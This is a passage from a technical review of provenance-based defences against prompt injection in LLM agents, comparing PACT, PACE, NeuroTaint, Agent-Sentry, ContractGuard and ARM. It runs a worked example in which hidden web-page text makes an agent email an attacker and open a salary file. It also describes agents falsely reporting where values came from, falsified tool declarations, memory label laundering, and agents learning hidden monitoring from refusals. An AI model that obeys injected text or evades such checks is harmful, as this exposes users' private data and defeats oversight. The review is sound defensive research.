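The user asks the agent to summarise a page and email the summary to Ana. The summary combines the user's request with the text of the page, so its tag is

merge(⟨{user}, USER, ∅⟩, ⟨{web page}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩) = ⟨{user, web page}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩

The email tool's contract classifies the recipient as a `target` and the body as `content`. Suppose the hidden text causes the agent to try to send a second email, addressed to the attacker.

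| Argument | Least trust allowed | Email to Ana | Email to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | USER | Address from the user: passes | Address from the page: fails |
| Body | EXTERNAL | Summary: passes | Summary: passes |
| Whole call | | Allowed | Blocked |

PACT stops only the second message, although the agent has read the page in both cases.

The attacker also wanted the salary file. PACT treats a file path as a `target` by default, so it would block the agent from opening a file whose path came from the page. It would also block a path that came from a search of the user's drive, because TOOL_OUTPUT ranks below USER. An agent asked to find last year's tax return and open it would need a looser contract or an exception.

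PACT has no equivalent of CaMeL's list of readers. If the user had asked the agent to open the salary file for another purpose, its trust levels would not keep the salary out of Ana's email, because the email body accepts text from any source. A developer could forbid the file tool as an origin for email bodies, but this would also stop the user from deliberately emailing a file's contents.

### Why a single verdict on a whole call must err

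Fan and colleagues prove that roles can achieve something that is impossible for a simpler monitor, which they call a flat monitor. A flat monitor labels each tool high-risk or low-risk, and blocks a call to a high-risk tool if any argument falls below one fixed level of trust.

Consider these two calls to the same email tool:

W: recipient from the user, body from the web page

A: recipient from the web page, body from the web page

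W is the user's task and A is the attack. Both calls have at least one argument from the web, and the flat monitor checks only whether a call contains any untrusted argument, so it treats them the same. If it blocks email calls that contain web text, it blocks W, which is a false alarm. If it allows them, it allows A. A monitor that requires the label USER for the recipient and accepts EXTERNAL for the body allows W and blocks A.

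The proof covers only monitors that judge calls in this way. A rule like Microsoft's policy for Teams, which compares the recipient with the people allowed to read the message, also gives a single verdict on the whole call. The proof does not apply to it because the verdict depends on the recipient's identity.

### Whether FIDES and CaMeL judge only whole calls

A CaMeL policy receives the capabilities of every argument, so it can treat a recipient differently from a body. Willison's example is a rule about the recipient alone. These sources on CaMeL contradict Fan and colleagues, who describe both FIDES and CaMeL as judging whole calls and therefore unable to make this distinction.

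The claim is partly right about FIDES. Costa and colleagues' design lets a policy treat the recipient and the body differently. However, the policies in their AgentDojo tests did not check arguments, and the setting in Microsoft's release covers the whole tool call.

PACT's contribution is therefore narrower than the paper suggests. It offers a standard set of roles, so developers do not have to write a new function for every tool, and it applies them to an agent that can change its plan.

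The mistake also affects the comparison. For the tests with perfect labels, Fan and colleagues wrote their own versions of FIDES and CaMeL, based on the approach they attribute to each system. These versions cannot show how the original systems would have performed with rules for individual arguments.

### PACT with perfect labels

The main diagnostic test had 17 scenarios involving email, files, code, calendars and other tools. The researchers supplied the correct provenance for every value. The error counts imply that nine scenarios were legitimate actions and eight were attacks.

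| System | Legitimate actions allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| FIDES, rewritten for the test | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL, rewritten for the test | 33.3% | 100% |
| PACT, level L2 | 100% | 100% |

PACT also made no errors in 50 further scenarios or in 30 test cases created after the contracts were final. These results support the logic of the design but don't show how well it would work in practice, because the researchers chose scenarios that depend on distinguishing one argument from another and gave PACT the right labels.

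### PACT with inferred labels

In a real deployment, software has to work out the roles and origins. Fan and colleagues' system drafts a contract from each tool's description and argument names. To find a value's origin, it first looks for an exact match in the user's messages and earlier tool results. If that fails, it uses rules of thumb and then a language model. On 20 real MCP tools, it assigned 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of origins correctly.

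Fan and colleagues then ran PACT on AgentDojo with 74 contracts that the system had written. Security here is the share of attacks that failed.

| Model | Tasks completed: no defence | CaMeL | PACT | Security: no defence | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% | 92.6% | 100% | 100% or 96.3% |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% | 88.9% | 100% | 100% or 96.3% |
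| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 88.9% | 100% | 100% |

On the three models the paper calls the strongest, PACT reached 100% security and completed 38.1–46.4% of tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL. That description is doubtful, since Qwen-plus, which is not one of the three, completed the most tasks of all five models without a defence. For Qwen-plus and Qwen-turbo, the paper gives a security figure of 100% in its results table but 96.3% in its text.

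The test gives better evidence about utility than about security. Only one to three of its 27 injection tasks succeeded against each undefended agent, so PACT's 100% security means it stopped at most three more attacks per model than no defence would have. A defence that let through a tenth of such attacks would still have about a 6% chance of stopping all 27. PACT's task completion rate was 2 to 15 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's.

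The FIDES figures from the same test deserve little weight. Security with FIDES was never higher than without a defence, and it was lower with two models. But in Costa and colleagues' own tests, FIDES with its checks on stopped every attack its policies covered.

Setting each argument's threshold by its role made a clear difference. For comparison, Fan and colleagues gave every argument the same threshold with the weakest model. The agent completed 14.4% of tasks when every argument required USER. It completed 18.6% when every argument accepted EXTERNAL, but security fell to 92.6%. PACT also completed 18.6% of tasks, with security of 96.3%.

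Mistakes in assigning roles matter most when they are systematic. In a controlled test, security was still 88% after the researchers mislabelled half the roles at random, with PACT's additional policies switched on. When they labelled every `target` as `content`, security dropped to 40%. A bad rule in the software that drafts contracts could cause that kind of error across many tools.

Mistakes about where a value came from mostly affected tasks that carried text from the web into an email, as the web-summary agent does. The most serious error was labeling a tool's output as more trusted than it should have been, because the monitor would then allow the call.

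In a small seven-day deployment, PACT blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls, though 267 calls are too few to reveal rare false alarms. Setting up contracts for the deployment's 15 tools took only 75 minutes.

### What PACT leaves out

PACT checks the arguments of a tool call but not the agent's decision to make it. A hidden instruction could tell the agent to empty the user's trash folder, and if the tool for this takes no arguments, PACT has nothing to check. Fan and colleagues exclude all attacks in which the model calls a dangerous tool using only trusted values.

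The page could also influence a choice between trusted values. Suppose the user writes, "Email the summary to Ana, but don't tell Tom yet", and gives both addresses. If text on the page leads the agent to email Tom, his address still counts as USER because it matches the user's message, so PACT would allow the email. CaMeL would be safer here, because its planner fixes the recipient before any model reads the page.

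PACT also does not cover harmful text in a permitted argument. The page is allowed to supply the body of Ana's email, so it could put a phishing link there. CaMeL has the same weakness unless a policy also restricts the body.

These gaps show up in PACT's results on Agent-SafetyBench, which covers many kinds of unsafe behaviour besides prompt injection. PACT blocked 74.7% of the unsafe cases. It did best on loss of property (90.1%) and worst on misinformation (48.1%), where the harm is usually in the text.

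### PACE: checking what the user authorised

PACE (Provenance-Aware Capability Enforcement), from October 2026, adds a check on whether the user authorised the effect of a call. Before the agent acts, PACE turns the user's request into a permission with limits on purpose, resources, arguments, budget and time. Text that the model writes cannot create or widen a permission. If the user asks only for a summary and an email to Ana, the permission does not cover emptying the trash, even though that call has no suspicious argument. In principle, PACE therefore covers the choice of tool, which PACT does not.

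For its second check, PACE keeps a graph of the values, tools and resources in a session. When the agent proposes a call with an unsafe effect, PACE looks for a path to that effect from untrusted or protected data. If it finds one, it finds the smallest change that would cut the path, which usually means blocking the call.

Suppose the agent copies a paragraph from the web page into the email to Ana, and the administrator has classed outgoing email as unsafe. The graph then has a path from the page to the email, so the path check flags the email to be blocked. The authority check, however, finds that the user asked for this email. In the version that Li, Wang and colleagues tested, that finding can override the path check and allow the email to be sent. If the model instead summarises the paragraph, the graph may contain no path, because PACE cannot reliably trace text that a model has rewritten.

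Li, Wang and colleagues prove their guarantees for a stricter version that doesn't allow such overrides and rechecks any call PACE has modified. The tested version can apply some repairs without another check. The proofs therefore don't fully cover the tested version.

The tests used eight benchmarks and three models. The next table gives the results on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, again for the most effective group of attacks.

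| Benchmark and model | Attack success: no defence | PACE | Tasks completed: no defence | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 0.0% | 62.6% | 59.7% |
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% | 5.1% | 75.7% | 75.3% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Luna | 100.0% | 8.1% | 73.8% | 72.1% |
| AgentDyn, Qwen-3.8-27B | 32.5% | 0.0% | 63.4% | 60.5% |
| AgentDyn, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19.5% | 0.1% | 65.0% | 63.6% |
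| AgentDyn, GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.5% | 0.0% | 74.8% | 73.6% |

These attacks were far more effective against undefended agents than the ones PACT was tested on, so they are a harder test of security. PACE also kept nearly all of the agent's usefulness on AgentDyn, where CaMeL completed no tasks with two of these models and 3.75% of tasks with the third. PACE was less effective on an enhanced version of the InjecAgent benchmark, where 30.8% of attacks still succeeded with GPT-5.6 Luna.

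Li, Wang and colleagues also switched parts of PACE on and off in 1,167 cases with the Qwen model. On the AgentDojo cases, either check alone cut attack success from 37.4% to zero. The agent completed 76.8% of tasks with no defence, 67.2% with the full system, 64.6% with the authority check alone and 13.6% with the path check alone. The researchers attribute most of the security gain to the authority check, and found no security benefit that only the full combination provided.

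On the AgentDyn cases in the same experiment, the full PACE system cut task completion from 66.7% to 33.3%, whereas the loss on the whole AgentDyn benchmark was under 3 percentage points. The subset had a different mix of tasks, which suggests that the loss depends heavily on what users ask the agent to do.

In a smaller test, an attacker had up to 50 attempts at each of 30 goals that the user had not authorised, and could revise its injections in response to the defence. The attacker achieved 21 of the goals against the undefended agent and none against PACE. The test used only one model, and with only 30 goals, the 95% confidence interval for PACE's failure rate extends to 11.4%.

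## Labels that are lost, false or revealing

PACT and PACE, like the earlier designs, need a correct label when the policy engine decides. A label can be lost when a model rewrites the labeled text, and a tool's own declaration can result in the wrong label. Even when every label is correct, a refusal gives the agent information that no label covers.

### How content loses its label

If an agent copies a sentence from a web page into an email, a program can find the copy by comparing strings. This doesn't work if the agent paraphrases the sentence, or if the sentence only influences which tool the agent calls next. A single label for the whole context avoids this problem within one session, but not when the agent saves notes for later sessions.

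*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent with long-term memory loses provenance labels. The agent condenses what it has read into short notes, and a line from a web page can reappear in a later task as the user's own preference or a confirmed procedure. Removing injected phrases does not help, because the harm comes from the note's new authority, not its wording. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds that nobody can recover the origin from the note's text later, so the system has to save the source when it writes the note.

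A similar loss occurs when one agent hands work to another. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) studies claims of authorisation that an agent passes on without mentioning that they are unverified. A safety monitor further along then has to judge the claims without being told this.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) measured the effect of losing a source's label in a memory system that gives less weight to less trusted sources. A false web statement that a software project had changed its database never misled the system when it came directly from the web. When the same statement arrived through a trusted tool and took on that tool's rank, it misled the system every time. Restoring the statement's original low rank prevented this, but the paper left building software to carry ranks through such tools to future work. The system also ignored a true correction because it came from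 a low-ranked source.

### NeuroTaint: reconstructing influence after a run

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, try to recover lost provenance from an agent's log. Their program, NeuroTaint, looks for three kinds of influence:

- **Explicit content:** text from the page appears in a tool call, perhaps reworded.
- **Implicit control:** the page affects whether the agent makes a call, or which tool it uses, but none of the page's text appears in the call.
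- **Delayed reuse:** the agent stores the content in one session and uses it in another.

NeuroTaint builds a graph of the agent's tool calls and records which sources could have reached each one. When the agent writes to memory, NeuroTaint saves the labels beside the stored text and restores them when the agent retrieves it. At each sink, it compares the arguments of the call with every source that could have reached it, using up to four tests:

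1. NeuroTaint adds a unique random marker to each source's text. If the marker turns up in the arguments, the agent copied the text.
2. It measures the longest sequence of characters that the two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by that of the shorter text. In most cases, a result of 0.15 or more counts as a match.
3. It converts both texts into vectors that represent their meaning. A cosine similarity of 0.60 or more usually counts as a match, even if the wording is different.
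4. It splits the source into short passages and compares each one separately, because one injected paragraph barely affects the vector for a long page.

If all four tests fail, NeuroTaint checks for implicit control. It replaces the source's text with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the same call. If not, NeuroTaint reports the source as an influence.

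In the web-summary attack, this last test could link the hidden instruction to the agent opening the salary file, even if the file's name never appeared on the page. The result is still only a prediction by the judging model, and the confidence score comes from the same model.

NeuroTaint detects influence but not whether that influence is harmful. It would also flag the legitimate email to Ana, because a summary of a page depends on the page. Someone still has to decide whether the influence matters, and Cai and colleagues tried giving that decision to another model. With Claude Opus 4.6 reviewing the flagged cases, the combined system raised no false alarms and caught 89.5% of the unsafe cases.

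The audit also runs after the agent has finished, so it could not stop the salary file from leaving. It adds only about a quarter of a second per run, which makes it practical for finding tools that need a stricter rule.

### What the NeuroTaint scores measure

TaintBench, a benchmark by Cai and colleagues, has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted content is meant to influence a sink. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that is old by late 2026 standards. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of real influences that the detector found.

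| Detector | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed influences | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 13 | 92.1% | 93.5% |
| FIDES, as set up for the test | 108 | 106 | 92 | 50.5% | 54.0% |

Tossing a coin would give about 50% for both measures, so the FIDES result looks wrong. Because FIDES labels the whole context, it should catch almost every influence within a session but also raise many false alarms. In the test, however, it raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses. Cai and colleagues probably tested a narrower rule, or one that did not work properly with those frameworks.

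The two detectors nearly tied on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two older benchmarks that score unsafe actions, so NeuroTaint's advantage appears only on the benchmark its own developers wrote. The low number of false alarms is the more useful result, because it suggests that an auditor can often tell when a page and a later tool call are unrelated.

Rewording caused most of the misses. NeuroTaint found every influence that left a marker or a shared string, but only 88.2% of those that required comparing meaning. It found 92.5% of the cases of implicit control. Most false alarms came from texts on the same topic or from facts that the model could have known without reading the source.

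When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent, recall fell to 54.7%. Part of the fall may be because a stronger model sometimes refuses the harmful step, which leaves no influence to detect. TaintBench still counts such a run as a miss because its labels are based on each scenario's intended outcome.

### Agent-Sentry: asking the model for its sources

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) checks provenance before a call runs. It adds fields to every tool argument. In these fields, the agent must report where the value came from and whether it copied, derived or generated it. *Agent-Sentry* removes the fields before the tool receives the call.

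For the email to Ana, the agent should report that it copied the address from the user's request and derived the body from the web page. For the email to the attacker, it should report that it copied the address from the page. Agent-Sentry turns the reports into a graph and puts each proposed action through up to three checks:

1. A classifier trained on earlier runs estimates the probability that the call is malicious. Its 17 inputs include the share of arguments from untrusted tools and the order of the preceding calls. Below 0.33 the call runs, and from 0.66 upwards it does not. Anything in between goes to the next check.
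2. A lookup allows the call if its recipients, account numbers and similar values appeared in earlier harmless runs and come from trusted sources that contain them.
3. A language model decides the remaining cases by comparing the call with the user's request and short excerpts from the untrusted sources.

A second version replaces the classifier with rules that combine 11 hand-written detectors.

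Provenance is most clearly useful when the same value is right in some cases and wrong in others. In one set of tasks, users sometimes wanted to email a contact called Lily, and sometimes an injection told the agent to email her. Progent, an earlier system that lists the values each tool may receive, had to permit her address everywhere or nowhere. Agent-Sentry can detect that the address came from a tool result and not from the user, and send the call to the judging model.

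Sequeira and colleagues built a benchmark of 5,380 recorded runs and tested Agent-Sentry on it and on AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks. They replayed the runs and counted how many harmless ones it let through and how many successful attacks it would have blocked.

| System and test | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry with classifier, new benchmark, unseen tasks | 96.4% | 96.8% |
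| Agent-Sentry with classifier, trained on the new benchmark and tested on AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| Agent-Sentry with rules, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, unseen runs | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Agent-Sentry with rules, fitted to the same AgentDojo and AgentDyn runs | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| Progent, AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 93.7% | 88.4% |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 31.0% | 99.3% |

The paper's abstract leads with the 95.1% and 94.3% figures, which come from rules fitted to the test runs. Sequeira and colleagues argue that this is fair because the policies for Progent and CaMeL also reflect knowledge of the whole benchmark. The figures for unseen runs are a better guide for someone deploying the system on new tasks. On those runs, Agent-Sentry blocked more attacks than Progent but also stopped about twice as many harmless runs.

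The judging model did nearly as well alone. With a carefully tuned prompt, it allowed 98.0% of the harmless runs in the new benchmark and blocked 95.4% of the attacks. With an untuned prompt, the figures were 82.0% and 75.5%. The provenance checks therefore add little accuracy over a well-tuned judge on this benchmark. They do make the system faster, and because only 3.1% of decisions reach the judge, they limit its exposure to the attacker's text.

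### When the reporting model is the one misled

The same model reads the hostile page and reports the sources. If text on the page can cause the model to email an attacker, it may also cause the model to report that the user supplied the address.

Agent-Sentry checks the model's reports of where values came from. It searches the text of earlier untrusted results for each value, whatever source the model named. If the model reports copying a value from a trusted source, the value must appear in that source. A source that does not exist counts as untrusted. In the web-summary attack, Agent-Sentry should therefore catch a false report about the source of the attacker's address, because the address appears on the web page.

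These checks compare strings, so if the model has reworded a value or assembled it from several pieces, Agent-Sentry has little to rely on except the model's own report of where the value came from. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that the checks "reduce rather than eliminate" this dependence, and suggest a separate model for tracking provenance as future work. Their tests gave similar results across three styles of injection, but none of the attacks aimed to corrupt the reports, so the tests don't measure how often a false report would succeed.

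In their survey of provenance research, Wang and colleagues rank a model's reports about its own sources as the weakest kind of record. A harness can log directly that a tool returned a page, but someone must run a replay or some other test to infer whether the page changed the agent's decision. The model's own report is weaker still, because a model can cite a passage it never used or act on one it never mentions.

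Honest reports can also leave out the influence that matters. Sequeira and colleagues say that an injected action always has at least one argument from an untrusted tool. This is false for the instruction to empty the trash, which PACT also misses. It also doesn't help when the page leads the agent to email Tom instead of Ana, because the body comes from the page either way. The classifier might notice an unusual order of calls, but the rule-based version allows any call that matches no rule.

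Tainting the whole context handles both cases, as long as a rule restricts those tools in an untrusted context. The table compares the three approaches.

| Question | Whole-context label | NeuroTaint | Agent-Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines the origin? | Code, from everything the agent has read | Text matching, then a model's prediction | The agent's report, checked against the text |
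| Can it stop the call? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it cover a page that only influences the choice of tool? | Yes, within the session | Usually | Only if the pattern of calls looks unusual |
| Can a misled agent remove the label? | No, unless the content leaves the context | Not directly, though heavy rewording can hide the link | Sometimes, with a false report that leaves no matching text |
| What is the main cost? | It restricts many unrelated actions | It finds harm only afterwards | It needs examples of normal runs and may miss false reports |

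Of the three, only a whole-context label does not rely on an estimate of what influenced the model. But the FIDES tests showed that it has major drawbacks.

### When a tool's declaration is false

Many of the designs also depend on declarations about each tool. In FIDES, for example, a setting marks the fetch tool's output as untrusted. If someone changed that setting, a hostile page would enter the context as trusted, and a rule against emailing from an untrusted context would no longer apply. MCP requires distrust of hints from untrusted servers, but distrusting a declaration does not show whether it is false.

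Iyer and Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, study this weakness in a system they had built earlier. Their gate hides dangerous tools from the agent, on the principle that an agent cannot call a tool it does not know about. The gate decides what to show by reading each tool's "contract", which declares what the tool needs before it can run, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. It then finds the most efficient sequence of tools that reaches the user's goal and shows the agent only the next one, provided that any risky tool has the authorisation it needs.

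In the threat model, an attacker can alter any declaration or make a tool behave differently from its declaration. The attacker cannot change the gate, forge a trusted signature or alter a protected copy of the original declarations. The agent obeys every injected instruction it can, so the results do not depend on whether a model refuses.

Lowering a tool's declared risk had no effect when the tool had no place in the task, because the gate excluded it regardless of risk. The attacker had to make the tool look useful by falsifying both what it needed and what it produced. Changing those two fields together succeeded for all eight dangerous tools in the test. Changing only the risk rating, or only the required authorisation, succeeded 25% of the time. A company with limited time to check declarations should therefore start with what each tool needs and produces, at least if it uses this kind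 of gate.

### What a trusted copy restores

Iyer and Babu's defence, ContractGuard, sits between the list of tools and the gate. It adds three checks:

- **Signature:** ContractGuard rejects a declaration without a trusted signature and uses the protected copy instead. If it has no copy, it removes the tool.
- **Comparison:** it compares the important fields of a signed declaration with the protected copy, which they call an attestation, and restores any that differ.
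- **Behaviour:** after a tool runs, it discards any effect that the tool had not declared, so the gate cannot rely on that effect later.

The next table gives the share of attacks that succeeded as they added each check.

| Attack | No defence | Signature | Signature and comparison | All three checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An untrusted party declares that a dangerous tool is a shortcut to the goal | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
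| A declaration with a trusted signature claims that a tool can grant an authorisation it should not | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The declaration is honest, but the tool grants an undeclared authorisation when it runs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Iyer and Babu then searched every combination of changes in their model, 256 for each tool, and found none that defeated all three checks. The search had exposed a gap in an earlier version of the defence, which inspected only some fields of a signed declaration. They also tested two of the attacks on six commercial and open-weight models, including Claude Opus 4.8. With every model, one attack succeeded in 100% of trials and the other in 88% when the defence was absent, and neither succeeded when it was in place.

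The zeros are strong evidence that the logic is sound. They are weaker evidence about a real deployment, because the test used a simulated registry of 100 tools in which every effect was a variable that the software could read. A real server might secretly send its input elsewhere and return an ordinary result, and the behaviour check would not detect this.

The behaviour check also comes too late for irreversible actions. If a tool emails the salary file without having declared that it sends email, ContractGuard can stop the gate from relying on that effect, but it cannot recall the message. Iyer and Babu recommend adding a dry run, a sandbox or human confirmation before such actions.

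ContractGuard works only if the protected copy is correct. If an attacker changes the copy, ContractGuard will restore the attacker's version. The company could also introduce an error itself, for example by reviewing the fetch tool, mistakenly recording its output as trusted and signing the record. The signature would prevent later tampering but would not correct the mistake. Someone also has to review new tools and legitimate updates, because ContractGuard removes any tool and reverses any change it has no record of.

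*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) uses a simpler check that needs no signatures. A gateway called the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM) stores a fingerprint of each tool's input format when the agent first uses it, and refuses later calls if the format changes. This catches a server that alters the format after gaining the user's trust. It does not catch a server that was malicious from the start, or one that keeps the format but changes what the tool does.

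### What a refusal tells the agent

If the gateway correctly refuses to let the web-summary agent open the salary file, no private data enters the context. But an "access forbidden" error, unlike a "file not found" error, reveals to the agent that the file exists. The hidden instruction could then make the agent put that fact in an email. Under FIDES with only a public cap on email, the message would pass because the context is still public.

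In what Chinaei calls causality laundering, an agent attempts a protected action, learns something from the denial and reveals it in a later call that looks harmless. The later call uses no data returned by the first, but would have been different without it. Costa and colleagues' guarantee for FIDES doesn't cover such leaks, because it applies only to data that tool calls carry directly.

One denial usually reveals very little, perhaps only that a file exists, but repeated attempts could reveal how a company organises its private data. Chinaei cites *Noticing the Watcher* (Jiralerspong, Kondrup and Bengio, 2026) as evidence that agents learn from refusals. The paper reports that models can infer hidden monitoring from blocked actions alone.

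### Recording the calls that never ran

ARM sits between the agent and its MCP servers and keeps a graph of calls, results and individual fields within results. It also adds a node for each denied call, which ordinary provenance graphs leave out because a denied call produces no data. ARM then draws an edge from that node to the agent's next call. Chinaei calls this a counterfactual edge because the next call might have been different without the denial.

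Before a call c runs, ARM applies two tests to the graph. It blocks the call if

MinTrust(c) < θ

or if a path from a denied call reaches c through a counterfactual edge. MinTrust(c) is the lowest trust level of any data behind the call, and θ is the minimum that the policy requires. In the salary example, the email follows directly after the refusal, so ARM blocks it even though no private data went into it.

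The edge depends only on the order of the calls, because the gateway cannot observe the model's reasoning. If the user's legitimate email to Ana came straight after the refusal, ARM would block that too. Taken literally, the published algorithm would then record this block as another denial and link it to the next call, so one refusal would block every later call in the session. However, Chinaei says that ARM can miss leaks several calls after a denial. This implies that later calls do run, so the working software may differ from the published algorithm.

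Either way, ARM's rule blocks useful work. An agent that FIDES refuses can often finish the task another way, but under ARM it would lose at least its next attempt.

Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-built scenarios, comparing it with a simpler check that accepted any value found earlier in the session's tool history.

| Scenario | Simple check | ARM |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emails a fact it inferred from a denial | Allowed | Blocked |
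| A formatting tool rewrites text from an untrusted email before the agent sends it | Allowed | Blocked |
| A contact record contains a trusted name and an untrusted address, and the agent writes to the address | Allowed | Blocked |

The decisions took less than a millisecond. But Chinaei designed each scenario around a feature that the simple check lacked, so the result was almost certain in advance. The tests used no live models or standard benchmark, and Chinaei reports no false-alarm rate.

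Existing systems such as FIDES can miss leaks through denials, as Chinaei argues, but only under some settings. In the web-summary case, the instruction to leak comes from a page that has already made the context untrusted. If the email tool refuses to run in an untrusted context, FIDES blocks the message without needing a record of the denial. ARM's extra edge matters most when a system tracks only where data goes, or when a developer has relaxed the integrity rule so that Ana can receive her summary.

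A gateway could also make its refusals less informative, for example by giving the same answer for a protected file and a missing one. This would reveal less to the agent about the user's private data, but the agent would also be less able to explain to the user why the task had failed.
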